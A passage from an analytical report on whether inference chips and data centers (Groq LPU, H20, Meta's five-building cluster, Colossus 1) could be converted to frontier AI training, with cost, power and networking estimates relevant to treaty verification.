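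A fleet big enough for a frontier run would have that many anyway. ServeTheHome lists the rack at 315,000 TFLOPS in 8-bit numbers, roughly as fast as 160 H100s in the same format. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 630 racks, with 160,000 LPUs and a total of 80 TB of SRAM. The small memory therefore rules out training on a few racks, but for a frontier run it mainly adds expense and inconvenience.

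The other unusual feature of the LPU is its fixed order of operations. A GPU schedules its work while it is running, and if some data arrives late, it switches to other work. On the LPU, the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, sets the whole schedule in advance. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* describes execution as predictable down to the clock cycle. The compiler also schedules the traffic between chips, so the arrival time of each piece of data is known in advance and the network doesn't need hardware that makes a sender wait.

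An inflexible order of operations does not seem to rule out training dense models, though Scher and Thiergart mention it as a possible reason why some inference chips cannot usefully train. Dense models use all their weights on every token, so every training step performs the same operations on the same amount of data, and a compiler could schedule the backward pass in advance too. The difficulty is writing this compiler and making it work across tens of thousands of chips. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a group of 32,000 chips has a failure every 82 minutes. GPUs can wait for a slow chip, but LPUs on a fixed schedule have to stop and start again, perhaps with a new schedule that leaves out the broken chip. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to schedule, because nobody knows in advance which experts a token will need.

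Overcoming all this might take a capable team a year or more, though that is a guess. There is also little reason to try, because Nvidia sells the LPX to work alongside its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that can hold the whole training state by itself. An owner with both would train on the GPUs and could use the LPUs to generate text, including reinforcement learning rollouts.

### The H20 can train, but slowly

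Nvidia made the H20 for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The rules limited a chip's total arithmetic speed and its speed relative to its size. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia cut down the processor of the H100 until it met both limits, and AMD did much the same with its MI308. Nvidia had no need to cut the memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* takes its specifications from a reseller's listing:

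| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 148 TFLOPS | about 1,000 TFLOPS |
| Arithmetic speed, 8-bit | 296 TFLOPS | 1,980 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

The H20's links inside a server are as fast as the H100's. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists their speed as 900 GB per second, counting both directions. The H20 also has the same architecture as the H100, so it can run the same training software.

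The H20 meets all four conditions, so its owner has nothing to rewrite, but the chip is slow at arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H20s do 5.9e18 FLOP per second, so a run of 5e26 FLOP takes about 980 days, compared with 145 on as many H100s. Finishing in 145 days would take about 680,000 H20s. Training in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did with V3, could halve the 980 days, but it would speed up H100s just as much.

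For serving, however, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) say in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 runs language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. Its higher memory bandwidth alone would make it 19 percent faster. The H20 is faster only while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. With one-byte weights, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck above about 37 tokens per pass over the weights on an H20, compared with about 300 on an H100. The H20 is also much slower at prefill.

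Serving capacity is therefore a poor guide for a rival state trying to estimate training capacity. A fleet of 100,000 H20s can generate text as fast as 119,000 H100s but train only as fast as 15,000. A state that estimated the fleet's size from the number of users it serves could overestimate its training capacity eightfold. The difference hardly matters under a strict treaty, because the same fleet would take only two days to reach the limit of 1e24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft.

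Because the H20 computes slowly, a slow network also lengthens its training runs by a smaller proportion. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing a 25-gigabit port, exchanging gradients doubled the length of a run on H100s. On H20s, computation takes 64 seconds per step and the exchange still takes ten, so the run is only 16 percent longer. The owner of an H20 fleet would therefore gain far less than an H100 owner from rebuilding the network before training, and could prepare quickly even though the run itself would be long.

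### Newer inference chips are moving closer to training chips

AWS seems to have stopped developing a separate line of chips for inference. It documents two generations of Inferentia and three of Trainium. Trainium2 has 96 GiB of memory, and AWS rates it at 667 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, three and a half times Inferentia2's speed. If Amazon now serves most of its models on Trainium, the chips it uses to serve them can also train models.

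For comparison, 100,000 chips of each type would need the following time for 5e26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization:

| Chip | Speed per chip | Length of the run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,000 TFLOPS | 145 days | – |
| Trainium2 | 667 TFLOPS | 217 days | – |
| Inferentia2 | 190 TFLOPS | 760 days | network between servers |
| H20 | 148 TFLOPS | 980 days | arithmetic speed |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,230 TFLOPS (8-bit) | 118 days | software for training, memory |

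The LPU figure is purely theoretical, since it assumes that training software exists and works as well as it does on GPUs. It also relies on 8-bit arithmetic.

Most other large companies' inference chips resemble Inferentia2 more than the LPU. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 as an inference chip in January 2026. It has 216 GB of memory, so 75 chips could hold the 16 TB of training state, and Microsoft connects up to 6,144 of them in one cluster. It is fastest with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Training with these formats is more delicate but still possible, as V3 shows for 8 bits. Google advertised its 2025 Ironwood chip for "the age of inference", but customers can also train on it. Each chip has 192 GB of memory, and Google links up to 9,216 of them in one pod.

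Huawei splits its Ascend 950 into two versions that share the same processor, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decoding and training. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, while the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 TB per second. The 950PR is therefore a slower training chip with the same arithmetic units and links. For chips like these, software support for the backward pass is the least certain of the four conditions, but also the easiest to change, especially for a company that already writes training software for a closely related chip.

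The share of the world's AI capacity that could not train depends on which chips count as inference-only. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium supply most of the world's capacity, and all of them can train. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2023 that AWS alone had bought two million A100s and H100s, according to The Next Platform. If only chips like Groq's count as inference-only, the share is probably small. Including the H20, Inferentia2 and all other chips sold for inference would raise it considerably, but a rival could then learn little from the classification about what the owner can do.

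### Making chips unfit for training on purpose

Scher and Thiergart propose that treaty inspectors first exclude all hardware that is incapable of a large training run, so that they have less to monitor. A data center full of inference-only chips could then go on serving users without anyone reading its code. But they judge that the inference chips of 2024 are "not all sufficiently limited" for this. If an owner can convert a chip for training with modest effort, buying it doesn't prove that they can't train with it.

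They rate the feasibility of suitable chips as medium and expect development to take one to four years. That estimate dates from November 2024 and applies only if somebody tries to develop them. The companies designing inference chips have no commercial reason to make them bad at training. Hutt's account of Inferentia2 suggests that they have a reason not to, since AWS saved design work by using almost the same silicon for inference and training chips.

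A designer might think of blocking the backward pass itself. The trouble is that it consists of the same kind of arithmetic as the forward pass. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to get the output

y = Wx.

In the backward pass, the layer receives g, a list of numbers that says how the error depends on each part of y. It then calculates two things:

- Wᵀg, which it passes on to the layer before it (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged), and
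- gxᵀ, the correction to its own weights.

Both are matrix products, so a chip that multiplies matrices quickly for serving will compute these quickly too. Any block on training would have to be in the software, which would accept only approved programs and prevent developers from writing their own. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as low, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years, and say it may be impossible. They are more hopeful about the reverse approach, in which the chip runs only specific programs approved by an international authority, such as one particular model on one type of server. They expect this to take 2 to 5 years. It requires a chip that resists tampering by a state.

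Leaving out higher-precision number formats would do little to prevent training, since developers already train in 8 bits. Giving each chip little memory hinders training only on small fleets, as the LPU shows. The safest design would build the weights permanently into the circuits, so that the chip could not change them. Its owner would need new chips for every new model, which would be expensive because companies replace their models several times a year.

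The chips would also have to be extremely bad at training. A run of 5e26 FLOP takes 145 days on 100,000 H100-class chips, and a tenfold slowdown is enough to be useful because it extends the run to four years. With a limit of 1e24 FLOP, the same slowdown only extends the time needed to reach the limit from seven hours to three days. To keep 100,000 chips from reaching that limit within a year, each would have to train about 1,260 times more slowly than an H100. An accidental inefficiency in the design is unlikely to be that large, and a determined state would put its best engineers to work on reducing it.

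Another problem, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that inference-only chips are tied to how companies currently build AI, using transformers (the standard architecture of language models) and large pretraining runs. Such chips would give less assurance against training if reinforcement learning made up more of a training run. New chips would also not affect the millions of GPUs that companies have already installed, so a treaty would have to restrict the links between those GPUs instead.

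## Meta's conversion of five working data centers into one cluster

Even if all of a company's chips can be used for training, its individual buildings may be too small for a frontier run. Meta reached this limit in 2023. It had built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each using all the power of one building, and its researchers wanted a much larger one. Meta says it then emptied five production data centers at a single location and built a cluster of 129,000 H100s in them "in a matter of months".

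Meta kept the buildings, with their power supply and cooling, and replaced the racks that had been running live services for its users with racks of H100s. The case therefore shows how long it takes to bring chips together and connect them, which an owner has to do if an inference fleet is spread over many small sites. Preparing the cluster may well have taken longer than a training run of 5e26 FLOP, which the finished cluster could complete in about 112 days at 40 percent utilization.

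### When the conversion happened

"A matter of months" could mean three months or eleven, and reports disagree about the year. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit*, an account of a talk by Meta's vice president for infrastructure, Yee Jiun Song, dates the cluster to 2023. This is almost certainly a mix-up, because according to the same article Meta reached 24,000 H100s by 2023, and Meta dates its two clusters of that size to late 2023.

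The evidence for the end of 2024 is much better. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (December 2025) reports that the training cluster had 129,000 GPUs and 166 MW of power "at the close of last year". Meta (2024) also told investors that it was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, in a call that MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) dates to October 30. According to TweakTown's *Meta nearly finished with 100,000+ NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster*, The Information expected such a cluster to be complete in October or November. Neither the call nor the news report identifies the site, but Meta is unlikely to have finished two clusters of this size within weeks of each other.

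Meta hasn't published a start date. Its engineers got the assignment after the 24,000-GPU clusters had shown that more computing power gave better models, so the work can hardly have begun before the end of 2023. The conversion therefore took about a year at most from decision to full size. The cluster could start training before the last GPUs were ready, because Meta's network design lets the company add buildings one at a time.

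According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Meta needed two to three years to build its first five data centers in New Albany, Ohio. Reusing buildings instead of building new ones therefore saved a year or more.

### Moving services out and racks in

Meta had to move whatever was running on a rack before removing it. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes Song as saying that Meta had to take the buildings offline as quickly as possible without causing outages that users would notice.

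Meta was unusually well prepared for this. Its cluster-management software can move programs between regions, and Meta regularly disconnects or powers off parts of its infrastructure in drills to see whether its services keep running. But Meta normally keeps only enough spare capacity in a region to lose one failure domain, a group of equipment that could fail together. Losing two at once would probably take down the region. A traditional building has 12 failure domains, so five buildings have 60. Meta must therefore have moved most of their work elsewhere in advance, including databases that had to stay available throughout.

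An AI company would find this step easier, since it can load a finished model at another site in minutes if the weights are already stored there. The hard part is finding other GPUs to handle the requests. If the company has none to spare, it has to turn users away or serve them smaller models.

Meta next had to move thousands of racks. Song said that the company redesigned the loading docks, built robots to move the 1,000-pound racks and designed packaging that did away with crates. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, gives 16 H100s per rack, so 129,000 of them fill about 8,100 racks. If installation took six months, an average of about 45 new racks arrived each day, while the old ones were leaving through the same docks.

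An owner who already has the GPUs in five neighboring buildings can skip all this and go straight to the network.

### Connecting the buildings

Meta quadrupled the networking in the buildings, according to Song. Workers replaced hundreds of meters of fiber and dug trenches to connect the five buildings.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta joins neighboring buildings into one scale-out network, and Meta probably used that design here. Switches in each rack connect to a second layer of switches, which joins the racks of a zone. A third layer joins the zones of a building and links directly to the third layer in every other building. Between zones and between buildings, the network has 1/2.8 of the capacity needed for all GPUs to send at full speed at once, compared with 1/7 in the older Llama 3 clusters. Messages between buildings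 take 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

Each of the five buildings holds about 25,800 GPUs, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second port. To send 1/2.8 of its GPUs' combined traffic to the other four buildings, a building needs around 9,200 outgoing fiber links of the same speed. Since each link connects two buildings, the whole site needs about 23,000 links, with an optical transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light) at both ends of each.

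An operator in a hurry could manage with far fewer. Suppose that every building holds complete copies of the trillion-weight model from the earlier example and first averages its own gradients internally. The five buildings then have to average five gradients of 2 TB each. By the ring formula, every building sends

2 × 4/5 × 2 TB = 3.2 TB per step.

With 129,000 H100s, a training step on 63 million tokens takes 7.3 seconds. About 90 links per building, each running at 400 gigabits per second, would carry the 3.2 TB in 0.7 seconds, lengthening the run by at most a tenth. Those links would have a hundredth of the capacity that Meta's design provides. The delay between buildings hardly matters either.

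Meta had good reasons to build more network capacity between its buildings, since it runs many kinds of jobs and some ways of dividing a model among chips send much more data from one building to another. But someone who wants to train one particular model quickly could concentrate on the network inside each building and run relatively few fibers between buildings. A site with existing ducts might not need any trenches.

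Si and colleagues also wrote their own communication library after finding that Nvidia's standard one had limitations at this scale. With the new library, training jobs on 96,000 GPUs started up to 11 times faster, and Llama 4's training steps took up to 12 percent less time. Meta had also spent several years running training jobs on thousands of GPUs and had reduced the rate of interruptions about fiftyfold in that time. A company that has only served models would have to hire people with such experience or gain it during the training run.

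### The power budget

Meta says that one of its buildings typically has power in the low tens of megawatts. The cluster's needs depend on how much equipment besides the GPUs one counts. Three calculations give similar results:

| | H100s | Total power | Per building | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at 1.4 kW per GPU | 129,000 | 181 MW | 36 MW | 1.40 kW |
| Meta's figure for the cluster | 129,000 | 166 MW | 33 MW | 1.29 kW |
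| Planning example by Ardestani and colleagues | 108,000 | 150 MW | 30 MW | 1.39 kW |

The H100 itself uses up to 700 watts. The rest goes to processors, fans, switches, storage and supporting servers.

These totals are close to the most that five Meta buildings can deliver. Ardestani and colleagues describe a region, not necessarily the same one, in which each building has 12 main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each, enough to supply about 36 MW including the power for cooling. At a budget of 17.7 kW per rack, each building's share of the H100 racks needs 28.5 MW. That is just under the 30 MW of server racks that Meta's newer buildings support, and more than the 23 MW that its older ones support.

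Meta therefore seems to have chosen the size of the cluster to match the electricity it already had. The cluster has 25,800 GPUs per building, only slightly more than each of the two 2023 clusters, which each filled a building. Meta probably didn't need a new substation, which may be the main reason the conversion took months rather than years.

An inference site that already powers its GPUs may still lack enough power to train on them. Its operator may have installed more servers than the site can run at full power, because servers rarely all peak together when serving. Ardestani and colleagues plan for pretraining, even though their cluster can handle both pretraining and inference, because pretraining puts the highest demands on the power supply.

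If the site doesn't have enough power, the operator can limit the power of each chip with a fairly small loss of performance. On Nvidia's GB200, the Blackwell-generation chip that Meta installed after the H100, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cuts power by 17 percent but performance by only 5 percent. At 900 watts, the chip loses 12 percent of its performance. The operator has to lower the limit evenly across a training job, because a slower GPU would hold up the others. Meta therefore wrote software that monitors the load on each switchboard and gradually reduces the GPUs' power when the load reaches 97 percent of the switchboard's limit.

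### Cooling denser racks

A site with enough total power may still lack enough cooling where the chips are. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion among operators from ten organizations. Most of their facilities can take racks of up to about 15 kW, and good air cooling can raise this to about 20 kW. Water-cooled heat exchangers in the rack doors allow 40 kW, but other limits, mainly power, then leave much of the floor empty. For example, a hall designed for 400 racks of 10 kW has enough power for only 100 racks of 40 kW.

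The H100 racks in Meta's planning example, at 17.7 kW, are just within the range of air cooling, but its Blackwell racks are beyond it. Meta puts 72 Blackwell GPUs into two racks that together draw about 140 kW. Its traditional buildings have no liquid cooling system, so it adds four racks of air-assisted liquid cooling alongside these two. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the cooling racks, where fans transfer it to the hall's air, and the building's ordinary cooling then removes it.

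The two racks would draw close to 140 kW if every part ran at its maximum. Ardestani and colleagues budget about 99 kW because the parts rarely peak together and the budget assumes GPUs limited to 960 watts. Spread over all six racks, this comes to about 17 kW per rack, the same as for the H100s. The extra racks therefore use more floor space to make the new chips fit the old halls.

The Blackwell group holds only 72 GPUs in the space where six H100 racks hold 96, but Meta rates each Blackwell GPU at 2.4 times the performance of an H100. A 150 MW site can do about 1.9 times as much training with GB200s as with H100s. Meta later installed about 83,000 GB200s in one such region of air-cooled buildings. An owner can therefore install recent chips in an older inference site without rebuilding its cooling system, if the site has enough floor space and somebody can supply the cooling racks.

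### Why training makes the power draw swing

Training also changes how the power draw varies from second to second. While the GPUs exchange gradients, much of their arithmetic hardware is idle, and an H100's power can fall by 80 percent almost instantly (*EasyRider*, 2026). In synchronous training, this happens on all the chips at once.

If 129,000 H100s all cut their power draw from 700 watts by 80 percent at the same moment, the load would drop by 72 MW. Serving users with the same number of GPUs causes much smaller swings. If the GPUs formed 8,060 independent groups of 16, each with swings of the same size but at random times, the total swing would grow only with the square root of the number of groups and would typically be about 0.8 MW. The 72 MW is a worst case, since good software continues calculating during part of the data exchange, but the ninetyfold difference explains why a grid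 operator may have no trouble with a site until it starts training.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why the grid handles such swings badly. Power plants have to match demand at all times, but Nvidia estimates they can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. Regular swings are worse than single ones because they can excite a resonance, in which each swing strengthens the vibration left by the last. In the training job measured for the paper, most fluctuations were between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. That range overlaps the resonances of long transmission lines (below about 1 cycle per second) and neighboring generators (about 1 to 2.5). Turbine shafts have resonances starting at around 7 cycles per second, and can break if they vibrate for long enough.

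In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that stopped only after the plant went offline. Choukse and colleagues put the disturbance at about 200 MW and note that large training jobs could exceed this. The worst case for Meta's cluster is about a third the size of the Florida disturbance.

Utilities can respond by limiting how fast a site's load changes, how much it fluctuates within a short time, and how much of that fluctuation occurs at dangerous frequencies. An operator can comply in three ways.

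**Software** can make the GPUs run pointless calculations whenever their power draw would otherwise drop. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it used a considerable number of processor cores to monitor the GPUs, and an error in it could crash the training job. Meta's version runs all the time but backs off when it interferes with training. It reduces performance by less than 3 percent, and users turn it on with a single setting.

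**GPU hardware** can do the same more reliably. The GB200 lets the operator set a minimum power of up to 90 percent of its rated maximum. In a simulation of a real training job, this increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Short peaks can still reach 110 percent, leaving swings of a fifth of the rated power, which would break a rule allowing 10 MW of fluctuation for a 100 MW job.

**Batteries or capacitors** in the racks waste much less energy, since they charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while the GPUs calculate. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply of this general kind, which turns an instant drop in power draw into a gradual one over tens of seconds. Such storage requires new equipment in every rack. Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for the start and end of a job, when storage alone would have to be very large.

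Software is the obvious choice for smoothing power swings at a converted inference site because it needs no equipment deliveries, and H100s lack the GB200's built-in smoothing feature. It would slow training by a few percent and use some extra electricity, but would hardly require months of preparation.

Getting the utility's permission could take longer, because rules for such loads are still developing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a 2025 report on the risks of large new loads, cited in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). BrijeshW's blog post *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (2025) announced Microsoft's plans to work with Google, Meta, utilities and others on common standards. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that local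 feeders, transformers and protection systems were built for the smooth loads of ordinary industry and can't cope with the speed and size of the power swings. A government in a hurry could waive the rules, but the swings could still damage the equipment.

The swings might also help a rival state detect training, since a sudden rhythmic load at a known inference site would suggest that it had begun. But the measures that protect the grid from the swings also hide this signal. When Ardestani and colleagues turned on their smoothing software in a cluster spanning a region, the pulses from training disappeared from the cluster's power draw.

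### What a typical site would have to order

How much a conversion requires depends mostly on whether the GPUs are already in place. Suppose an air-cooled site serves models on 100,000 H100s in neighboring buildings, with low-bandwidth links between servers. It has the power and most of the cooling it needs, but lacks switches, transceivers and fiber. The new switches also need electricity. Ardestani and colleagues reserve 6 percent of the power for the network in their H100 plan, so the owner may have to reduce the GPUs' power slightly or switch off some servers.

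Bringing in newer chips takes more equipment. With Meta's layout, 100,000 GB200s need about 5,600 cooling racks and about 8,000 switches for the training network. Meta gave each GPU twice the usual bandwidth, so a cheaper network would need fewer switches.

The waiting times below are rough estimates for an ordinary commercial order in 2026. Actual times vary widely with the supplier and the importance of the customer.

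| Equipment | When a site needs it | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, transceivers and fiber | The existing network is too slow for training | 3 to 9 months |
| Air-assisted cooling racks | Blackwell-class chips go into air-cooled halls | 3 to 9 months |
| Switchboards and small transformers | The new racks need more power than a hall can distribute | about a year |
| Large substation transformers | The site needs more power from the grid | 2 years or more |

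Meta's conversion supports the estimate for the network, since the company obtained and installed everything within about a year in 2024, though demand for the same parts has grown since then. The estimate for large transformers reflects the long waits that utilities and developers have reported in recent years. Repairs are also slow. Two substation transformers at a Meta data center overheated in September 2023 and took three months to restore. The servers stayed on because the building had other sources of power.

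Planning adds time before the first delivery. Six to 12 months before a new generation of chips goes on sale, Meta uses the manufacturer's projections to decide how many a site can hold and begins installing the network and cooling for them. An owner converting a site around familiar chips can shorten this planning time considerably.

A large company may not have to wait for new orders. If it is building other data centers, it can redirect the switches, cooling racks and transceivers already on the way to them. It could also buy the parts a year early and keep them in a warehouse, where they would look like supplies for any other expansion. The conversion would then take as long as the physical work, which for GPUs already in place is mostly installing switches and laying fiber.

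## The attempt to join Colossus 1 to two other campuses

Unlike Meta's five buildings, which stood next to each other, SpaceX's three campuses were miles apart. SpaceX reportedly tried to train across them, gave up, and rented the oldest, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, to a competitor that uses it mainly to serve models. Colossus 1 had been one of the world's largest training clusters, so it already had the chips, power and internal network that an inference site may lack.

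### From empty factory to training in four months

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and permits, dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory. By September 2 the building held 100,000 H100s. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, says construction took 122 days and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. These are a vendor's figures, but the construction time is close to the 131 days between Epoch AI's dates.

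The first training job probably used only part of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100s were running on August 11, so the other 75,000 came online in about three weeks, or roughly 3,400 a day. That is nearly five times the average pace assumed above for Meta, which had to clear out old racks at the same time. Moving all of an owner's chips from many small inference sites into one empty building may therefore be as quick as connecting the sites. The building would need enough electricity, though, and xAI at first got part of its power from gas turbines on the site.

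By February 2025, Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. In July it added about 30,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the total at 276,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 5e26 FLOP in 52 days at 40 percent utilization.

### The reported failure

On June 12, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that SpaceX had been unable to make Colossus 1 work with its two newer campuses. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) says the company ran into latency when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to the other two, which are more than 10 miles away, and that aging network equipment made this worse. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian account of the same story, says SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on all three campuses as a single cluster. The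 two newer campuses contain mostly Blackwell chips, while Colossus 1 has a mixture. SpaceX decided that it would gain more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing it.

SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, a Chinese report on the story. A month earlier, Musk had written that he was fine with the lease because the company "had already moved training to Colossus 2", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. This is compatible with Bloomberg's story, since he didn't say why training had moved.

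The complaint about aging equipment is odd for a network less than two years old. Lockwood lists eight network cards per server and 400-gigabit Ethernet, so each H100 has about the same connection speed as the GPUs in DeepSeek's training cluster. The problem was more likely the equipment linking Colossus 1 to the other campuses.

### Why fast chips wait for slow ones

A straggler is a chip that holds up a synchronous training step. Suppose four chips share a batch of 120 texts. Two process 10 texts per second and the other two process 20.

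| | Each slow chip | Each fast chip | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 texts in 3 s | 30 texts in 1.5 s, then waits 1.5 s | 3 s |
| Shares matched to speed | 20 texts in 2 s | 40 texts in 2 s | 2 s |
| Fast chips alone | – | 60 texts in 3 s | 3 s |

With equal shares, the cluster wastes a third of its capacity, and the two slow chips might as well be switched off.

Matching the shares to the chips' speeds solves this, but it complicates the software. If each chip averages the gradient over its own texts, a plain average of the four results would give a text on a slow chip twice the influence of one on a fast chip. The software has to weight the gradients by the number of texts:

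g = (20g₁ + 20g₂ + 40g₃ + 40g₄) / 120.

Dividing the model is harder because the best split differs between a Blackwell rack of 72 GPUs and an H100 server of eight. A chip at one site then holds a different piece of the gradient from its counterpart at another, so the software must rearrange the pieces before averaging them. Engineers also have to tune the calculations for each type of chip and adjust the shares of work when heat or a fault slows a chip.

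Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* blames Colossus 1's poor performance on its mixture of chips. It relies on an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. But the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and does arithmetic at the same speed. If every chip got an equal share of the work, only the Blackwell chips, the GB200s, would have to wait for the others. Using Epoch AI's higher count of 30,000 Blackwell chips and Meta's rating of 2.4 H100s per Blackwell GPU, the site's chips are worth 272,000 H100s. With equal shares, they would do the work of 230,000, a loss of 15 percent. xAI could also have left the Blackwell chips out of its training jobs.

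The mixture matters much more once the site joins newer ones. The Information puts xAI's whole fleet at around 500,000 GPUs. If the 270,000 outside Colossus 1 are all Blackwell chips, the options compare as follows:

| Cluster | Speed, in H100s |
|---|---|
| The two newer campuses alone | 648,000 |
| All three campuses, equal shares | 500,000 |
| All three campuses, matched shares | 920,000 |

Adding Colossus 1 would make training 23 percent slower than leaving it out if the sites had equal shares of the work, but 42 percent faster if the shares were perfectly matched. SpaceX therefore had a lot to gain from the more difficult software needed to match the shares, but no reason to join the sites without it.

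Clusters of identical chips have stragglers too, and they delay large clusters most often. Suppose each server is unusually slow on one step in 10,000. In a cluster of 256 servers, the size DeepSeek used for V3, about 2.5 percent of steps would be delayed. With 12,500 servers, the original size of Colossus 1, 71 percent would be.

### Distance alone does not explain the latency

Ten miles of fiber delays a signal by about 80 microseconds each way. If the three campuses average their gradients in a well-planned ring, the data crosses between campuses six times per exchange, which adds half a millisecond. A training step on 63 million tokens would take the three campuses together about a second, so the delay would lengthen training by 0.05 percent.

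Badly planned software could cause long delays over the same distance. The 500,000 chips might form 500 groups, each holding one copy of the model. If the software ignores location when arranging the ring, about two thirds of the roughly 1,000 transfers in each exchange cross between campuses, and the delay grows to 53 milliseconds. Training software often exchanges gradients layer by layer. If the model has 100 layers and each exchange waits for the one before, the delays add more than five seconds to a one-second step. The well-planned ring would add only about 0.05 seconds in the same situation. xAI may well have found, as Meta did, that its existing communication software was unsuitable at this scale.

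Another likely cause is too little bandwidth. By the ring formula, each campus has to send

2 × 2/3 × 2 TB ≈ 2.7 TB per step.

With a one-second step, this exchange would fully occupy 53 links of 400 gigabits per second. With only ten such links, it would take over five seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A larger batch would help because the chips would exchange gradients less often. To an engineer watching the job, a shortage of bandwidth looks much like latency, because the data arrives late in both cases. 卜's article mentions both as possible causes of slow training between sites.

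Congestion could produce the same symptom even with enough links. When a switch's memory fills up, it signals the sender to stop, but data already on its way keeps arriving. About 100 KB can arrive before the sender reacts on a 200-meter link, and 8 MB on a 16 km link. A switch designed for use within one building may not have enough memory to hold that much for every link. If it runs out, it drops data that the sender has to transmit again. Several large flows can also end up on the same link while other links are idle. NVIDIA claims that its Colossus network reached 95 percent of its possible throughput, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet, but that was within a single site.

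Poor software, too few links or unsuitable switches all seem more likely causes than distance itself, since Google has trained models across data centers much farther apart. An owner could fix any of these problems with some months of engineering and new equipment. How long SpaceX tried is unknown.

### What 11 percent utilization would mean

The Information reported, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that xAI used only 11 percent of the computing power of its roughly 500,000 GPUs over a period of weeks. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most competitors struggle to exceed 40 percent, but that 11 percent was appallingly low. Reports on the lease often mention the figure, and Bug.hr and Tom's Hardware apply it to Colossus rather than to xAI's whole fleet.

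It isn't clear whether the 11 percent figure includes idle chips. Utilization normally refers to a running training job, but The Information partly attributes low values to the "bursty" way researchers work, with heavy use followed by quiet periods while they study the results. If the figure does include idle chips, a single long run on the same hardware could achieve far higher utilization.

If the 11 percent utilization figure is taken at face value, the example run on 100,000 H100s would take about 526 days instead of 145. The owner could spend a year repairing the network and software and still finish earlier if the repairs raised utilization to 40 percent. But a large cluster can partly make up for poor utilization. Colossus 1 alone would need about 191 days for the same run at 11 percent, so a rival state could not safely ignore it.

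The mixed chips can explain only a small part of the gap. Losing 15 percent of the site's capacity to waiting would lower utilization from 40 to 34 percent. Idle time, slow communication and hardware failures are more likely to explain the rest.

### Failures stop a training run but not a serving fleet

When a chip fails during synchronous training, the operator usually has to stop the job, replace the machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost work. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly caused by hardware, in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training. At the same rate per chip, a job on all 230,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 would stop every 13 minutes, and a job on 500,000 GPUs would stop every six minutes.

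The speed of recovery then largely determines utilization. Assume a failure every 13 minutes of running time:

| Job saves its state every | Restart takes | Share of time spent on useful work | Utilization, if 40 percent without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 75 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | about 30 percent | about 12 percent |

The second row happens to be close to xAI's reported figure, although nobody has published xAI's restart times. Better software can avoid most of the loss by dropping the affected group of chips and continuing with the rest, but a company has to develop and test that software at full scale.

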